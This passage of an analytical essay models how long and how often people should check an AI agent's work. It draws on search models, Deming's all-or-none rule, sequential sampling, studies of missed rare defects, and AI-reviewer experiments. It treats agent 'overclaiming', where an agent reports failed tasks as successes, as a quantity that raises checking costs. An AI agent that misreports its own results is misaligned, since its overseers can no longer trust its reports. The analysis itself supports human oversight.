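| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 26 min | 180 min |

The time a defect wastes matters as much as the defect rate. When d is 10%, a defect that wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600 justifies 24 minutes of checking, while one that wastes only an hour justifies none.

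Honest reporting also shortens the best check. For the earlier agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks, cutting the overclaim rate from 100% to 10% lowers d from 30% to 4.1% and shortens the best check from 17.8 minutes to 7.9.

### A better agent saves time, not defects

The column of escaped defects hardly changes. Above d†, a person who checks for the best length of time misses a defect in 0.85% of deliverables, whether the agent gets 3% of them wrong or 30%. Someone with a worse agent starts with more risk and has to search longer, but the decision to stop depends only on the remaining risk, so it's worth stopping when that risk falls to the same level.

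So a better agent makes the work faster but doesn't change its quality until d falls below d† and checking stops. If a manager switched to an agent that made a third as many mistakes and then looked only at client complaints, they might conclude that the new agent was no better, because the improvement would be in the time staff spent checking.

Checking time falls with the logarithm of the defect rate d, so a tenfold fall in d always saves 2.3κ minutes, or 11.5 minutes here, provided d stays above the threshold. If the stakes are high enough, going from 1% to 0.1% saves as much checking time as going from 10% to 1%, although the first change barely affects a score on an accuracy leaderboard. To let fewer defects escape, the checker needs either a lower κ, which means defects are easier to find, or a reason to treat each defect as more harmful.

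### Where the rule breaks down

These results depend on the exponential formula. Lijo also tried a curve where defects get harder to find as the search goes on, and one where they get easier. With these curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of d, and the rate of escaped defects changed with d.

Some checks need preparation, such as building up context before reviewing code. Suppose the preparation takes ten minutes, during which the reviewer finds no defects, and the search then goes as before with κ = 5. Checking is now worthwhile only if d is above about 3.8%, and just above that rate the best check takes 17.5 minutes. If an agent's defect rate falls from 4% to 3.5%, its user should stop checking altogether. Escaped defects rise from 0.85% to 3.5%, so whoever receives the work sees more mistakes even though the agent has improved. The change is still worth making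 because the total expected cost falls.

Some searches can also be completed. The brief has nine figures, so looking up all nine finds every wrong one. If the analyst looks them up in random order, each lookup is equally useful, so it's best to do all nine or none. Doing all nine is better when the defect rate is above about 4.6%, the same threshold as before. Below that rate, it's better to skip the lookups and leave any wrong figures in the brief.

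The formula for V assumes that the checker reads for the full time even after finding a defect. If the checker instead sends the work back at the first defect, Lijo calculates that escaped defects are 0.84% at a d of 2%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%. Slightly more defects then escape with a better agent, because fewer drafts go back early.

The opposite happens if the checker would never find some of the defects. Suppose a fifth of them are omissions that don't show up on the page. When d is 10%, 2% of deliverables have a defect that reading can't reveal, and total escapes are 2.85%. When d is 5%, total escapes are 1.85%. Only a better agent or a different way of checking can reduce escapes of this kind.

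Visual search experiments give some idea of which assumption is closer to the truth. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) showed people the same displays of letters twice and found that most misses were random. If misses are random, a second look is about as likely as the first to find a target, as the exponential formula assumes. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* used displays that mixed easy and hard targets, and people missed the same target both times on 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses were independent. Deliverables contain both obvious and subtle defects, so a second pass probably finds fewer defects than the formula predicts.

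### The cost of trusting too much

To use the rule, the checker needs an estimate of d. Suppose they over-trust the agent by a factor m, so that they believe the defect rate is d/m. They check for κ ln(m) minutes less than they should and let through m times as many defects. Lijo shows that the net loss per deliverable is

κ(m − 1 − ln m).

If d is 10% but the checker believes it is 1%, they check for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes. The share of deliverables with an escaped defect rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The checker's timesheet shows a saving of about 12 minutes, including time not spent on repairs, but the overall total for the deliverable rises by 33.5 minutes.

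An equal mistake in the other direction has m = 1/10. A person who believes that every draft is bad checks for 24 minutes, which wastes 11.5 minutes but catches nearly all the remaining defects, for a net loss of 7 minutes. Too much suspicion does less harm than too much trust because it only adds checking time, which grows with the logarithm of the mistake, while too much trust adds escaped defects in direct proportion to the mistake.

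A rough estimate of d is good enough. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, the checker loses 1.5 minutes by being too trusting or 1 minute by being too suspicious. The formula stops applying once an over-trusting checker skips the check altogether. After that, more trust does no further harm because everything already gets through.

The exact loss depends on the exponential formula. But Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, believing the defect rate is lower never gives someone reason to check for longer, so it can't reduce the number of defects they let through.

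### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

In the October 2026 experiment with errors planted in briefs, Lijo tested this by telling the AI reviewer what share of the drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile when the stated error rate is above 4.5%.

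When Lijo fixed the number of lookups at one, three or nine, the reviewer caught 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. These results fit a search with diminishing returns better than a straight line. The reviewer's first lookup landed on a bad line about twice as often as a random choice would.

When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it hardly ever checked only part of a draft. In 96% of the 120 reviews where the stated error rate was true, it made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it always did. The average number of lookups rose roughly with the logarithm of the error rate, as the search model predicts, but only because a larger share of the reviews were full checks. At 5%, making one lookup would have been about four minutes better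 per draft than making none or all nine.

In the next experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told the reviewer the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs (the 95% interval for the increase is 10 to 35 percentage points). Based on the times given in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes afterwards.

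The reviewer's reasoning was sound, since 3% is below the rate at which a full check is worthwhile, but the 3% itself was wrong. In all 20 reviews where it opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Every error it missed came from a line it never opened.

Adding a warning to the prompt that claims about the drafter's track record were unverified made almost no difference. In 26 of 40 further reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% error rate was unverified and then checked nothing. A wrong figure still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In a separate test with no stated error rate, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts. Anyone setting up an AI reviewer would do better to leave the error rate out of the prompt than to include one they haven't measured.

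The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, with no human reviewers. The errors were planted and the prompt stated the costs, which is rarely the case when a person reviews drafts. The results show how strongly a stated error rate can influence this model's checking, but a person might ignore the rate, or check the right line and still miss the mistake.

### When someone else pays for the mistake

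A person who knows the defect rate exactly can also check too little, because the escape cost c often falls on a client or a colleague. If the analyst bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, d† rises from 0.85% to 10%. At the brief's defect rate of 11%, the best check for the analyst then takes about half a minute.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model this conflict in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it and trust the result. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks they delegate, so it's best to delegate all of them or none. A tiny difference in how well someone checks, or how quickly they work by hand, can therefore switch them from one way of working to another.

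One of the paper's sets of numbers shows how this happens. The worker gets 75% of tasks right alone and the AI gets 65% right. A success rather than a failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Take a worker who can't spot the AI's errors at all:

- **Doing the task costs the worker 1.3 points of effort.** Delegating would save 1.3 points but lose 1.4, because the success rate falls by ten percentage points. The worker does the task by hand.
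- **Doing it costs 1.5 points.** Delegating now leaves the worker 0.1 points better off, so they trust the AI blindly. The employer loses about 2.2 points per task.

Skill at checking can cause a similar jump. For a worker who spends 1 point of effort on doing the task, working by hand is best until their checking skill reaches about 0.35 on the model's scale. Just above that, they delegate everything and check it, catching about 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%, and the employer is worse off than when the worker did the task by hand, until the skill reaches about 0.39.

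A better AI can also lower the share of tasks done correctly. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker who spends 1 point on the task and can't spot errors will switch from doing it by hand to blind trust, and the share done correctly will fall from 75% to 70%. None of these workers is careless or misinformed, and AI has made all their jobs easier. Overestimating the AI makes the problem worse.

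In the second case above, the employer could prevent blind trust by raising the worker's stake in success from 14 points to a little over 15. This isn't always as easy, because the same reward affects workers differently. In the model, rewarding the checking itself also helps if the employer can observe it.

Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician's diagnoses to illustrate it, not to test it. Over 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% of the time with AI. The AI alone matched it 36.8% of the time. Each case took the clinician about a third less time with AI. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better working alone. But the drop in accuracy is only two cases, so it could easily be chance.

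### Why people miss rare defects

As agents improve, the people who check their work see fewer defects, and psychologists have found that people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

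The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

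Part of this is optimal under the search model. Someone who checks for the best length of time misses a share d†/d of the defects, which in the earlier example is 8.5% when d is 10% and 85% when d is 1%. Eye-tracking studies of baggage screening support this. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is no target.

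But people also change how they judge what they see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they would say one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently change. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the average is probably too high. An analyst who has seen fifty clean AI-written briefs may therefore look at an odd margin and decide it must be right, a kind of miss that the exponential formula ignores.

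A checker's attention also drifts, and a timesheet would still count that time as checking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most of the participants' misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

A better agent is still safer, even though the checker catches a smaller share of its defects. With the miss rates from the mammogram study, 6% of all deliverables would be defective and pass the check at a d of 50%, compared with 0.3% at a d of 1%. Defects fall by a factor of 50, while missed defects fall by a factor of 20.

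The rarity of each type of defect also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an experiment in which players of a game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who often corrects typos in an agent's reports may still be poor at noticing the one report in a thousand with an invented source.

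Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that taking a majority verdict usually reduced mistakes, but increased misses in one condition where only 10% of images contained a target. In that condition, most individuals missed the target more than half the time. If three people each miss 60% of defects independently, a majority of them misses 65%. Sending the work back whenever any of them objects would cut misses to 22%, but would cause more false alarms.

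Most other remedies have not helped much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts that included making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also made them raise more false alarms.

### Why people accept wrong answers

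Unlike a baggage screener, someone checking an agent's work has a suggested answer to rely on, and it usually looks finished. People know that AI makes mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. But participants in another study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), were 32 percentage points more confident in their checking than their results justified.

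In the largest recent experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that faulty advice made people less accurate than they would have been without AI, even though consulting the AI made them more confident. They accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

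Accepting faulty AI advice is partly a reasonable response to low stakes, since little happens to a volunteer who gets a puzzle wrong. But PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a 20-cent bonus with instant feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, so people still accepted most of it. A larger bonus might have done more.

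Experience and training don't remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

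These radiologists failed with all the evidence in view, whereas the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment let errors through because it didn't look. More lookups would have fixed the reviewer's problem, but a person who looks and then defers to the agent won't catch the error by looking for longer. In the search model, such errors belong with those the checker never finds, and they limit how much extra time can help.

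A person who rejects a wrong answer may not have a better one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people working on questions where the AI had low confidence adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 29% of the time. The formulas leave out failed repairs, so they overstate the value of a check on tasks this hard.

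An explanation from another AI can make people worse at catching errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers, and people who received a language model's explanation missed more of the errors.

Since people misjudge their own checking, the safest way to estimate κ is to plant known defects in some deliverables and record how many the checker finds and how long each one takes. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use inserted cases in the same way. Twenty planted defects are enough to distinguish a checker who finds nearly all of them from one who finds half. Somebody has to remove any that the checker misses before the work goes out. The results may also overstate how well the checker does, because planted defects can be easier to spot than the agent's own.

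## Choosing how many deliverables to check

Someone who delegates the same kind of task every week has to decide how many of the deliverables to check, as well as how long to spend on each. Factories face the same question with the parts they buy. The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised them to check every part or none.

### The all-or-none rule

The analyst's briefs followed this rule, because when a full check finds any defect, the average cost is a straight line in the audit rate a:

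M + a(V + dR) + (1 − a)dc = M + dc + a[V − d(c − R)].

Every extra check therefore saves time if the defect rate is above V/(c − R) and loses time if it is below.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes two of Deming's examples. A television manufacturer paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit. A defective circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing would have broken even if 1% of circuits were defective. Only 15 in 100,000 were, so the tests wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 1 in 2,000. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so checking them all saved an average of 25 cents each.

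The rule assumes that the defect rate is known and stable. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means checking often enough to know that the supplier's process is under statistical control, meaning that its results vary only at random around a steady level. Deming (1975) argues in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that without statistical control, a manufacturer can't rationally predict quality or costs. The quality specialist Papadakis describes factories whose processes never became good enough to stop inspecting every item.

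A person with a new agent doesn't know d, and a new version of the model can change it. Checking a sample is worthwhile because it lets the person estimate d and notice when it changes. Checking can also deter bad work if the agent responds to audits.

### A task that takes longer to check than to do

Suppose a person can write a short research summary from papers they know in 60 minutes (H = 60), but needs 90 minutes to check one that an agent wrote (V = 90). The agent takes one minute (M = 1), the person has to rewrite a defective summary from scratch (R = 60), and a defect that goes undetected wastes ten hours (c = 600). The table shows the average minutes for each summary that the agent reports as done.

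| Defect rate (d) | Trust everything | Check 10% | Check everything | Write it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 15.5 | 91.6 | 60 |
| 5% | 31 | 37.3 | 94 | 60 |
| 10% | 61 | 64.6 | 97 | 60 |
| 20% | 121 | 119.2 | 103 | 60 |

Checking everything is never the best choice, because it always takes longer than writing the summaries by hand. Deming's rule is to switch from trusting to checking when d reaches 90/540, or 16.7%, but it leaves out the option of doing the work yourself. Here, someone who knows d should trust the agent when d is below 9.8% and write the summaries by hand when it is higher.

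With one summary in ten getting a check, the average cost is 10 + 546d minutes, which reaches 60 at a defect rate of about 9.2%. For an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks, that corresponds to an overclaim rate of about 24%. Out of 100 tasks, it can report about seven of its 30 failures as successes before delegating stops saving time. (The minute lost on each admitted failure lowers the limit only slightly.)

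At a defect rate of 1%, the spot checks add 8.5 minutes per summary and prevent very few escaped defects, so their main benefit is information.

### What the information is worth

Suppose the agent's defect rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. Trusting it without checking would take an average of 64 minutes per summary, so it's better to write the summaries by hand. If you knew the rate, you would trust the agent at 1%, saving 53 minutes per summary, and still write by hand at 20%. Knowing the rate is therefore worth an average of 26.5 minutes per summary.

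Spot checks also reveal when a good agent gets worse. If each defect has a probability a of being in the audited sample, an average of (1 − a)/a defects escape before a check finds one. That is nine at an audit rate of 10%, four at 20% and one at 50%. A higher defect rate doesn't change these averages, but it makes the defects arrive sooner.

If the agent's defect rate jumps from 1% to 20%, a 10% audit takes an average of 50 summaries to find a defect. By then the person has lost about 49 hours compared with writing those summaries by hand. More frequent checks would cut this loss, but they would cost more while the agent was still good. If such a jump happens about once every T summaries, the total cost is lowest at an audit rate of roughly

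a = 1.9/√T.

Auditing a fraction a of the agent's summaries takes an average of about 85a minutes per summary, and each jump in its defect rate wastes about 305/a minutes. The audit rate that best balances the two is about 10% if the agent gets worse once every 360 summaries, 19% if it does so every 100, and 6% if every 1,000. This assumes that the person stops delegating at the first defect they find. With a 10% audit, an agent whose defect rate was still 1% would cause a false alarm only about once every 1,000 summaries.

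A team that checks more work will find occasional defects even when nothing has changed. Deming warns against both adjusting a process that should be left alone and failing to adjust one that needs it. Control charts help avoid these mistakes by setting a limit on ordinary variation, often three standard deviations from the average. If a team checks 50 briefs a month from an agent with a 1% defect rate, it should expect an average of one defect every two months, and the limit is about 2.6 defects a month. The team therefore has reason to act only when it finds three or more in a month. That would happen in only 1.4% of months if the defect rate were still 1%, but in 89% of months if it had risen to 10%.

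The team needs to look at the share of checked work that is defective as well as the number of defects found, because that number also falls when the team checks less. Deming knew of a company that reduced the number of defects it found by getting rid of eight of its ten inspectors, but defective goods then started coming back with claims.

### How many clean checks are enough

If an agent's defect rate is d, the chance that n randomly chosen deliverables are all clean is (1 − d)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of d or higher with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, which requires

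n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d)

clean checks. For small defect rates this is close to 3/d, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. Ruling out the 9.2% break-even rate for the research summaries takes 32 clean checks.

| Defect rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Checking time at 90 minutes each | Chance that an agent with a 1% rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 hours | 13.1% |
| 9.2% | 32 | 48 hours | 27.5% |
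| 5% | 59 | 89 hours | 44.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 449 hours | 95.0% |

When a defect wastes ten hours and takes five minutes to find, as in the search example above, Lijo calculates that an agent must produce 352 clean drafts in a row before its user can justify no longer checking its work.

The test often rejects good agents. An agent with a 1% defect rate, far below the 9.2% limit, has a 27.5% chance of failing because it produces at least one defect in 32 summaries. An agent with a 5% defect rate would still save the person 23 minutes per summary, but it fails 81% of the time.

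It's best to do the 32 checks at the start. At an audit rate of 10%, they would be spread over 320 summaries, and a bad agent would do a lot of damage in that time.

The 48 hours of checking also overstate the time lost to the test, because the person gets 32 usable summaries that would have taken 32 hours to write. Testing an agent with a 1% defect rate takes about 17 hours longer than writing the summaries by hand, including the agent's time and the occasional rewrite. Each later summary saves 44.5 minutes with a 10% audit, so an agent that passes makes up the extra time after 23 more summaries. If the test summaries had no use outside the test, it would take 66 to make up all the time spent on it.

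Someone who thinks the agent's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20% also has to allow for the chance that it fails the test. An agent with a 20% error rate fails after an average of five checks, so testing it wastes only a few hours. Counting agents with a 1% error rate that fail by chance, the test saves as much time as it takes, on average, after about 34 more summaries.

For this person, requiring 32 clean checks is too strict. The test limits the chance of accepting an agent at the break-even rate to 5%, but accepting such an agent loses no time, since using it takes as long as working by hand. Rejecting an agent whose rate is 1% loses 44.5 minutes on every later summary. With 200 more summaries to go, requiring about 14 clean checks would be best, saving about ten hours more on average than requiring 32. A 95% confidence level makes more sense if the person fears a rate only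 a little above break-even, or has to justify the decision to others.

### Allowing a few defects

Rejecting an agent for a single defect is a simple form of acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* from NIST, the US standards agency, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military used it to test bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality. Similarly, 32 clean summaries are enough reason to use an agent, even though its defect rate could still be 1% or 8%.

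You can allow some defects in a larger sample and still keep bad agents out. Under each of these plans, an agent at the 9.2% break-even rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Plan | Chance that a 1% agent fails | Chance that a 5% agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| No defects in 32 checks | 27.5% | 81% |
| At most one in 50 | 9% | 72% |
| At most two in 67 | 3% | 66% |

The person has to choose the plan before starting. Suppose they plan to do 32 checks and allow no defects, but they find one and decide to do 18 more checks and allow one defect across all 50. An agent at the break-even rate would then have a 7.3% chance of passing instead of 5%.

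Financial auditors use similar tables. One from an American accounting guide, which the publisher McGraw Hill reproduces, gives an upper limit on the error rate for a given number of failures, with a 5% risk that the limit is too low. For 200 items, the limit is 1.5% if the auditor finds no failures and 3.9% if the auditor finds three.

Dodge and Romig's tables also account for failed batches. According to the standards body ASTM, each table minimizes the total amount of inspection, including the checking of every remaining item in a rejected batch. For the research summaries, it would be quicker to discard the rest of a failed batch and write those summaries by hand.

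The modern standard for a continuing series of batches is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), known as ISO 2859-1. Inspectors start with a normal plan, tighten it if quality falls, and can reduce it if quality stays good. If problems persist, they stop accepting batches on the basis of samples. The 2026 edition adds rules for skipping inspection of some batches once a producer has qualified. ISO recommends the method for records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so it could suit an agent that fills in hundreds of forms a week.

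Plans in this standard have an "acceptance quality limit". Baudin (2017) explains in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that this is the worst quality a plan will pass 95% of the time, though worse work can still pass. For example, a plan that checks five summaries and requires all five to be clean has a limit of about 1%, but an agent with a 10% defect rate would pass it 59% of the time.

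### Stopping when the evidence is clear

In a fixed plan, the person keeps checking even when the answer is already fairly clear. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) proposes weighing the evidence after each check and stopping as soon as it is strong enough.

For the research summaries, the test compares defect rates of 1% and 9.2%. A defect is 9.2 times as likely if the higher rate is true, while a clean check is only about 8% less likely, so it takes about 26 clean checks to outweigh one defect. If the person stops once the evidence favours one rate by about 19 to 1, the rule is:

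- Start a count at 35.
- Subtract 1 for each clean check and add 26 for each defect.
- Trust the agent if the count reaches 0, and stop using it if the count reaches 69.

An agent with a 1% defect rate passes 97% of the time, after an average of 45 checks. That is about as reliable as allowing two defects in 67 checks, but takes a third fewer checks. An agent with a 9.2% defect rate passes a little under 5% of the time. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average at either defect rate.

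The saving can be larger in manufacturing, where ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) gives a figure of up to 85% for very good batches, compared with a single fixed sample. But inspectors can misunderstand the rules more easily and can't know in advance how long the work will take, so the standard recommends these plans only when individual checks are expensive. The research summaries meet that condition because each takes 90 minutes to check. If the agent's defect rate is between 1% and 9.2%, checking can continue for a long time, so the person should also set a maximum number of checks before starting.

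### Choosing which deliverables to check

Financial auditors commonly examine all the largest items and sample the rest. An earlier standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, bases sample size on how large a misstatement the auditor can tolerate, the acceptable risk of missing one, and the characteristics of the accounts.

The analyst can do the same with an agent by applying the all-or-none rule separately to each group of tasks. Suppose 5% of the analyst's briefs are defective, and a check still takes 27 minutes. If a defect in an internal brief would waste five hours, a check saves 14.5 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes, so it isn't worthwhile. If a defect in a client brief would waste 50 hours, a check saves 149.5 minutes on average, so it is worth checking every one. If a defect in one of the research summaries would waste 100 hours, the best choice would be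 to write that summary by hand.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the current standard on audit sampling, treats wrongly doubting an accurate account mainly as a loss of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. Someone who rejects a good agent doesn't have that safeguard, because they stop giving it work and never learn that it was good.

Checking mostly deliverables that look risky, such as those where the agent reports low confidence, inflates the estimate of d, but the person can correct for this by weighting each group's defect rate by its share of all the deliverables. Suppose an agent is confident about 160 deliverables, of which 2% are defective, and unsure about 40, of which 20% are defective. Checking equal numbers from each group would give an estimate of 11%, while weighting the two rates would give the true rate of 5.6%.

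In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 8,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.5 had answered with 80.5% accuracy. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, revealed whether 200 of them were right, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. The weighted estimates of accuracy were right on average, even though the model's stated confidence was often far from its true accuracy.

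The typical error depended heavily on how the 200 checks were divided among the confidence groups. It was 4.6 percentage points when each group got an equal number, and 2.5 points when the numbers were proportional to the groups' sizes. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so an equal split was worse than ignoring confidence. Most answers were in the high-confidence group, and an equal split put too many checks in the small groups.

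In theory, the estimate is most precise when groups that are larger or have defect rates closer to 50% get more checks. Choi and colleagues used the true rates to divide the checks this way, and the error fell only slightly, to 2.4 points. A real checker wouldn't know those rates, so dividing the checks in proportion to group size is a sensible default.

### When checks miss defects

So far, we have assumed that every check finds any defect present. But according to an earlier PCAOB standard, an auditor who examines every item can still fail to recognise a misstatement. Checking a larger sample doesn't solve this problem.

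Let s be the share of defects that a check catches and x the share of good deliverables that it wrongly rejects. The share that the checker rejects is then

r = sd + x(1 − d), which gives d = (r − x)/(s − x).

Choi and colleagues use an equivalent correction for imperfect human labels. Suppose a checker catches 70% of defects, like the radiologists who missed 30% of cancers in ordinary screening, and wrongly rejects 2% of good summaries. If the checker rejects 9% of all summaries, the agent seems just below the 9.2% limit, but its true defect rate is 10.3%.

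Clean checks are weaker evidence too. If the checker never rejects good work but catches only 70% of defects, ruling out a defect rate of 9.2% takes 46 clean checks instead of 32. The person also needs good estimates of s and x, which they could get by planting defects or having a second expert repeat some of the checks.

### Using an AI reviewer to estimate the defect rate

An AI reviewer can check thousands of deliverables cheaply, and the same formula corrects its verdicts. A person still has to check some of the same work to measure the reviewer's s and x. Choi and colleagues asked when using the reviewer takes fewer human checks than auditing the agent directly.

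They found that it saves money if

(√A + √(jD))² < d(1 − d),

where j is the price of an AI review divided by the price of a human check. A measures the uncertainty in s and x:

A = [d√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − d)√(x(1 − x))]² / (s − x)².

D measures the uncertainty in the share of work that the AI reviewer rejects:

D = r(1 − r) / (s − x)².

Cheaper AI reviews reduce only the part of the cost that depends on D. If A is greater than d(1 − d), even a free AI reviewer doesn't save money.

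If an agent has a 10% defect rate, an AI reviewer that catches 70% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of good work is right 92.5% of the time. But measuring the reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate takes 54% more human checks than auditing the agent's work directly. A reviewer that caught 90% of defects and wrongly rejected 1% of good work would need only a fifth as many human checks as a direct audit. Using it would save money as long as a human check cost at least 4.1 times as much as an AI review. With human checks at $70 and AI reviews at 50 cents, estimating the agent's defect rate this way would cost about 29% as much as a direct audit.

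In practice, few AI reviewers were that good. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, and only six of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct audit. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needed 31% fewer. On a benchmark of questions with images, no pair saved any labels.

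The AI reviewer paid for itself in the six successful pairs if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. A 90-minute expert check costs more than $21.55, but the pairs were tested on multiple-choice questions, and the models may be much worse at judging research summaries.

The comparison also leaves out the work of finding examples to measure s. With a defect rate of 1%, finding 30 real defects takes about 3,000 random checks, and those checks would already give a good direct estimate of d.

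It's often better to combine the two kinds of check, using a method called *prediction-powered inference*. The AI reviewer checks everything, while people check a random sample and use the differences between their verdicts and the AI's on that sample to correct the AI's overall result. With enough data, even the weaker reviewer in the example would reduce the number of human checks needed by about 37%. Choi and colleagues note that with few human checks, deciding how much weight to give the AI's verdicts can add considerable uncertainty.

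### When past checks stop being a guide

All these calculations assume that future work will resemble the work already checked. ISO intends its sampling plans for a series of batches from one producer using one process, and requires separate plans for different producers or processes. By the same logic, the count should restart after a new model version, a major change to the prompt or a different set of tools. Someone who delegates ten summaries a month needs more than three months to complete 32 checks, and the model may well have changed by then. Clean results from 32 checks of the old version don't show that the new one is below the limit, though a short test on a saved set of tasks can show whether it has obvious problems.

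Each new kind of task needs its own checks, because an agent that summarises clinical trials well may do badly on economics papers. Testing the agent separately on five task types, to the same standard, would require 160 clean checks. Pooling the task types takes less work, but good results on four can hide bad results on the fifth.

Failures can also cluster. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that defects occur randomly and independently, but a broken search tool could spoil every summary an agent writes that day. Suppose the 32 clean summaries came from four batches, and each batch had to be all good or all bad. They would then count as only four observations, and d could still be as high as 53%.

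Spot checks can be more useful, however, when defects are clustered. If the summaries come in batches of ten and 5% of the batches are entirely defective, checking one summary from each batch will catch every bad batch. Including the time to rewrite those batches, this takes 13 minutes per summary, compared with 31 for trusting everything and 60 for writing by hand. The all-or-none rule doesn't apply here because checking one summary shows whether the other nine are defective.

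Rare disasters are the hardest to detect by sampling. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean checks, or about 4,500 hours at 90 minutes each. Baudin describes a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. Checking 260 parts from a new batch of 1,000 only raises the chance that production receives no defective part from 99.6% to 99.7%.

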